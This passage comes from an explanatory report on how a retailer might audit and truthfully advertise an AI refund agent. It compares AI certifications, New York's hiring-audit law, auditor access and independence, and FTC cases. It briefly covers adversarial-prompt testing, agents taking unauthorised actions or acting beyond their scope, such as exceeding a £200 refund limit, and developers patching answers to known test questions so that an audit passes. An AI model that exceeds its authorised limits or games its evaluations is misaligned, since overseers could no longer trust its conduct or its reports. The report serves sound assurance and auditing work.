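Finally, the result applies only to the version of the agent that the retailer tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the vendor changed the model every month, the retailer would have about 4,200 conversations with each version and would need to check 2,995 of them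 to make the same claim about each one. A new tool or a reworded rule could also invalidate the result, though the retailer controls when it rewords its rules.

### What the existing certificates attest

The retailer is unlikely to hold an AI certificate, but its vendor may well display several. These certificates are attestations, or signed statements that a control exists or works, and they cover very different things.

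**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. Auditors first review documents and hold meetings, which takes one or two days according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. They return some weeks later to examine how the organisation manages its AI in practice. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, from the audit company LRQA, says this second visit should confirm, among other things, that staff have put the policies into practice and that the organisation has completed at least one internal audit. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

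An auditor might ask to see how the vendor dealt with an agent that gave a wrong refund. But the certificate covers the vendor's management, so a vendor could run an excellent process and still sell an agent that breaks rules in 1% of conversations. In 2025, the international standards bodies added rules that set out the competence certification bodies need (EVS, *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems*, 2025).

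**SOC 2** is a report by an independent accountant on the controls of a company that provides services to others, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, the accountant might pick 25 former employees and check that the company closed their accounts.

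Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. A vendor could in principle add this subject and have an accountant test a control on refunds. A report on security alone does not show whether the agent follows the £200 rule.

**AIUC-1** comes closest to examining an agent's conduct. AIUC, the insurance company that employs Trout, launched it in 2025. Sensiba, one of the accredited audit firms, says that before an agent gets a certificate, an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must undergo tests with thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman, the first accredited firm, says AIUC runs those tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report.

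One AIUC-1 requirement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, bears directly on refunds. At least every three months, outside experts must test whether the agent carries out unauthorised actions, accesses restricted information or makes decisions beyond its scope. The evidence is a report covering the risks tested, the method, the findings and the repairs. The requirement sets no maximum failure rate, so a buyer has to read the report to learn how often the agent failed. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists similar quarterly tests for harmful answers and for answers outside the agent's scope.

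In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that the framework doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools. For some controls that require judgement, documents alone can be enough evidence. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. The retailer should also ask about its own rules. A vendor's test may show that the agent resists attempts to steal data, but nobody at AIUC has seen the four sentences of rules the retailer wrote.

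The vendor chooses and pays its auditor in all three schemes. AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it wrote the framework, tests the agents, certifies them and sells the insurance. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on bad agents because they insure them. This does give AIUC an incentive to reject bad agents, but only where the insurance covers the losses.

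Fini's *AIUC-1* describes the insurance to buyers as a financial guarantee behind the certification. The retailer may not benefit from that guarantee, because a vendor's liability insurance covers what the vendor owes, and the contract may limit that to £24,000.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) is a proposed scoring scheme rather than a certificate. It lists twelve subjects on which a firm can score an agent, including authority, policy enforcement, tool safety and human oversight. Scores run from 0 ("uncontrolled") to 4 ("assured"). A documented rule that the firm doesn't consistently automate scores 2, and a rule that software enforces while the agent runs scores 3. A 4 also requires the firm to monitor the control, keep evidence and be able to replay decisions. Sure wants agents to score at least 3 on high-risk subjects before they go live, so the retailer's written £200 rule would fail until software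 enforced the limit.

The most useful part of the framework is its distinction between recording what an agent does and controlling what it can do. In one example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment when anything above $50,000 needs approval. The firm has to show that the payment could not take effect before approval, and a log isn't enough. But the examples are invented, so their improved scores are not evidence that the framework makes agents safer. Sure states that the framework is not a product certification or a "regulatory safe harbor". The full set of a dozen documents would overwhelm a shop with 40 staff.

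| Scheme | What the examiner checks | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents, then how the organisation manages AI in practice | Every three years, with yearly audits in between | The certified company |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's chosen controls worked | Usually every year | The company that the accountant examines |
| AIUC-1 | Documents, code, settings and logs, plus the agent's conduct in tests | Audit every year, tests every three months | The certified company |
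| CAGE-1 | Evidence of control, and the agent's conduct in invented scenarios | Before launch, with periodic reviews | Whoever decides to use it |

None of these schemes gives a violation rate for a particular customer's rules. At best, they help support the claim that the vendor's product has a control.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest experiment in making firms publish audits of AI. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and sex bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Like the retailer, most of these employers rent the tool from a vendor, though the audits concern hiring rather than refunds.

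In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Many of the others may have broken the law, but the researchers couldn't tell, because it applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its scores more weight would need an audit. The researchers also couldn't determine whether the law had reduced discrimination.

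In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the subject, but the team published its data and code. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

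Three quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and in some of those the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can't show whether the hiring tool favours any group, because the scores didn't come from the tool. When auditors used real records, the law let them pool data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit containing few or none of its own applicants, even if its pass mark differed from everyone else's. Similarly, a retailer that cites its vendor's average violation rate may be relying on a figure that includes little or no data from its own business.

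Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 20 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 120 women and the ratio is 0.67. If all 20 were women and the tool advanced them, it advanced 60 of 120 and the ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

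The retailer could face the same uncertainty. If it found 10 breaches in a sample of 1,000 conversations but had no tool-call records for another 50 of them, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 60. It should publish the number of conversations with missing records as well as the number of breaches it found.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They also had difficulty comparing a tool's audits from one year to the next because the audits didn't give its version number.

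DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York City reviewed 32 companies' audits under its AI hiring law and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit supplied by a vendor complies with the law.

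These results don't show that auditing AI is futile, because the law never set a limit on bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so a firm can obtain an audit without learning much about its tool.

### Access and independence

An auditor who can only type messages and read the replies has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors miss rare failures, and they can't study a system's parts separately. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

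If an agent declines a £260 refund in a test, the model may have followed the written policy, the harness may have blocked the call, or the payment system may have refused it. These can look the same in the chat window. The difference matters because the model might behave differently tomorrow, while the payment system's refund limit should still work.

Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with dangerous behaviour in advanced models, for which they want auditors to inspect the model's internal workings. The retailer's auditor needs less access. It can estimate a violation rate from a random sample of real conversations with complete records, without knowing why the model behaved as it did. To verify that the agent can't exceed a limit, the auditor needs the settings, code and permissions around the model, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Only the vendor and the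 integrator can grant it. *Null Compliance* reports that employers and their auditors in New York usually had no direct access to the vendor's system.

Access doesn't help if the auditor doesn't want to find violations. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the emissions standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

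Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for audits of leading AI developers, including disclosure of financial ties and rules against shopping for a favourable auditor. They rank audits in four levels by how much the auditor must trust the company's own statements. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the two highest aren't yet feasible. Several of these researchers work for organisations that audit or insure AI, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but their ranking doesn't present current audits favourably.

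In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of selling unsupported attestations. DeepDelver's *Delve* alleged that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and sent those customers to auditors who signed without checking. ComplianceHub reports that 493 or 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were said to be essentially identical. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

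Templates could explain identical wording, but not evidence of meetings that never took place. These are allegations, and Oliver stresses in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that he hasn't verified them. Several customers still announced that they were moving to other platforms. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. A retailer could protect itself a little by asking its vendor for the full report instead of the badge and checking whether the report's description matches the product the retailer rents.

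### Repeating the vendor's assurance

The FTC expects a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised its online service as "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order in 2025 forbids it from making such claims without evidence. A shop that announces "our agent always follows our refund policy" without checking any conversations has made the same kind of mistake.

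A test result can also be misleading if it comes from the wrong cases. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the underlying model had been built for academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. In another case that year, accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website comply with accessibility guidelines, which had been believed by business customers that wanted to comply.

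Nair (2026), in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counts at least 13 FTC cases since September 2024, all about marketing claims. The article seems to be machine-written, so the count may be off, but it fits the better-known cases. It suggests that a business currently runs more risk with the FTC by overstating what its agent can do than by using an agent that performs poorly. Nair adds that the FTC can pursue a vendor for supplying deceptive material that other businesses repeat. The FTC used that theory against Rytr but later cancelled the order, so the theory may pose little risk to vendors.

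A retailer that writes "our AI agent is certified to follow our policies" because its vendor has an AIUC-1 certificate is making its own false claim, and the vendor's liability wouldn't excuse it. The same applies in Britain, where advertising rules require a business to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, and consumer law bans displaying a quality mark without authorisation. The retailer could truthfully write that its vendor's product holds the certificate, if it gives the version and date, but few customers would learn anything from that.

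### What the retailer could publish

Suppose that the retailer has set a £200 ceiling in its payment system and can download complete records. In December, two members of staff read 1,000 of November's conversations, chosen at random, and compare them with the order and payment records. They find that the agent broke the rules on refunds or promises in ten. With ten breaches in 1,000, the retailer can reject a violation rate of 1.7% or more at 95% confidence. (All of these figures are assumptions.) It could then publish this:

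> Our chat assistant is an AI agent, and it sometimes breaks our rules. Our payment system blocks any single refund above £200 from the assistant's login. Our integrator last tested this on 3 November 2026. Our staff read 1,000 of the assistant's November conversations, chosen at random, and found that it broke our rules on refunds or promises in ten of them. We are 95% confident that the same check of every November conversation would have found breaches in fewer than 1.7%. We may have missed some breaches, and nobody outside the company has checked these figures. If the assistant refuses you a refund, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision.

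The statement leaves out the goodwill rule because the retailer has no agreed standard for a reasonable complaint. It also makes no claim about what text the model received, because only the vendor could support such a claim. An outside reader could make the figures more credible by checking a random sample of 300 of the same conversations.

If the vendor changes the model in December, the November figures will still be accurate for that month, but the retailer will need a new sample before it can make any claim about the agent its customers are now using.
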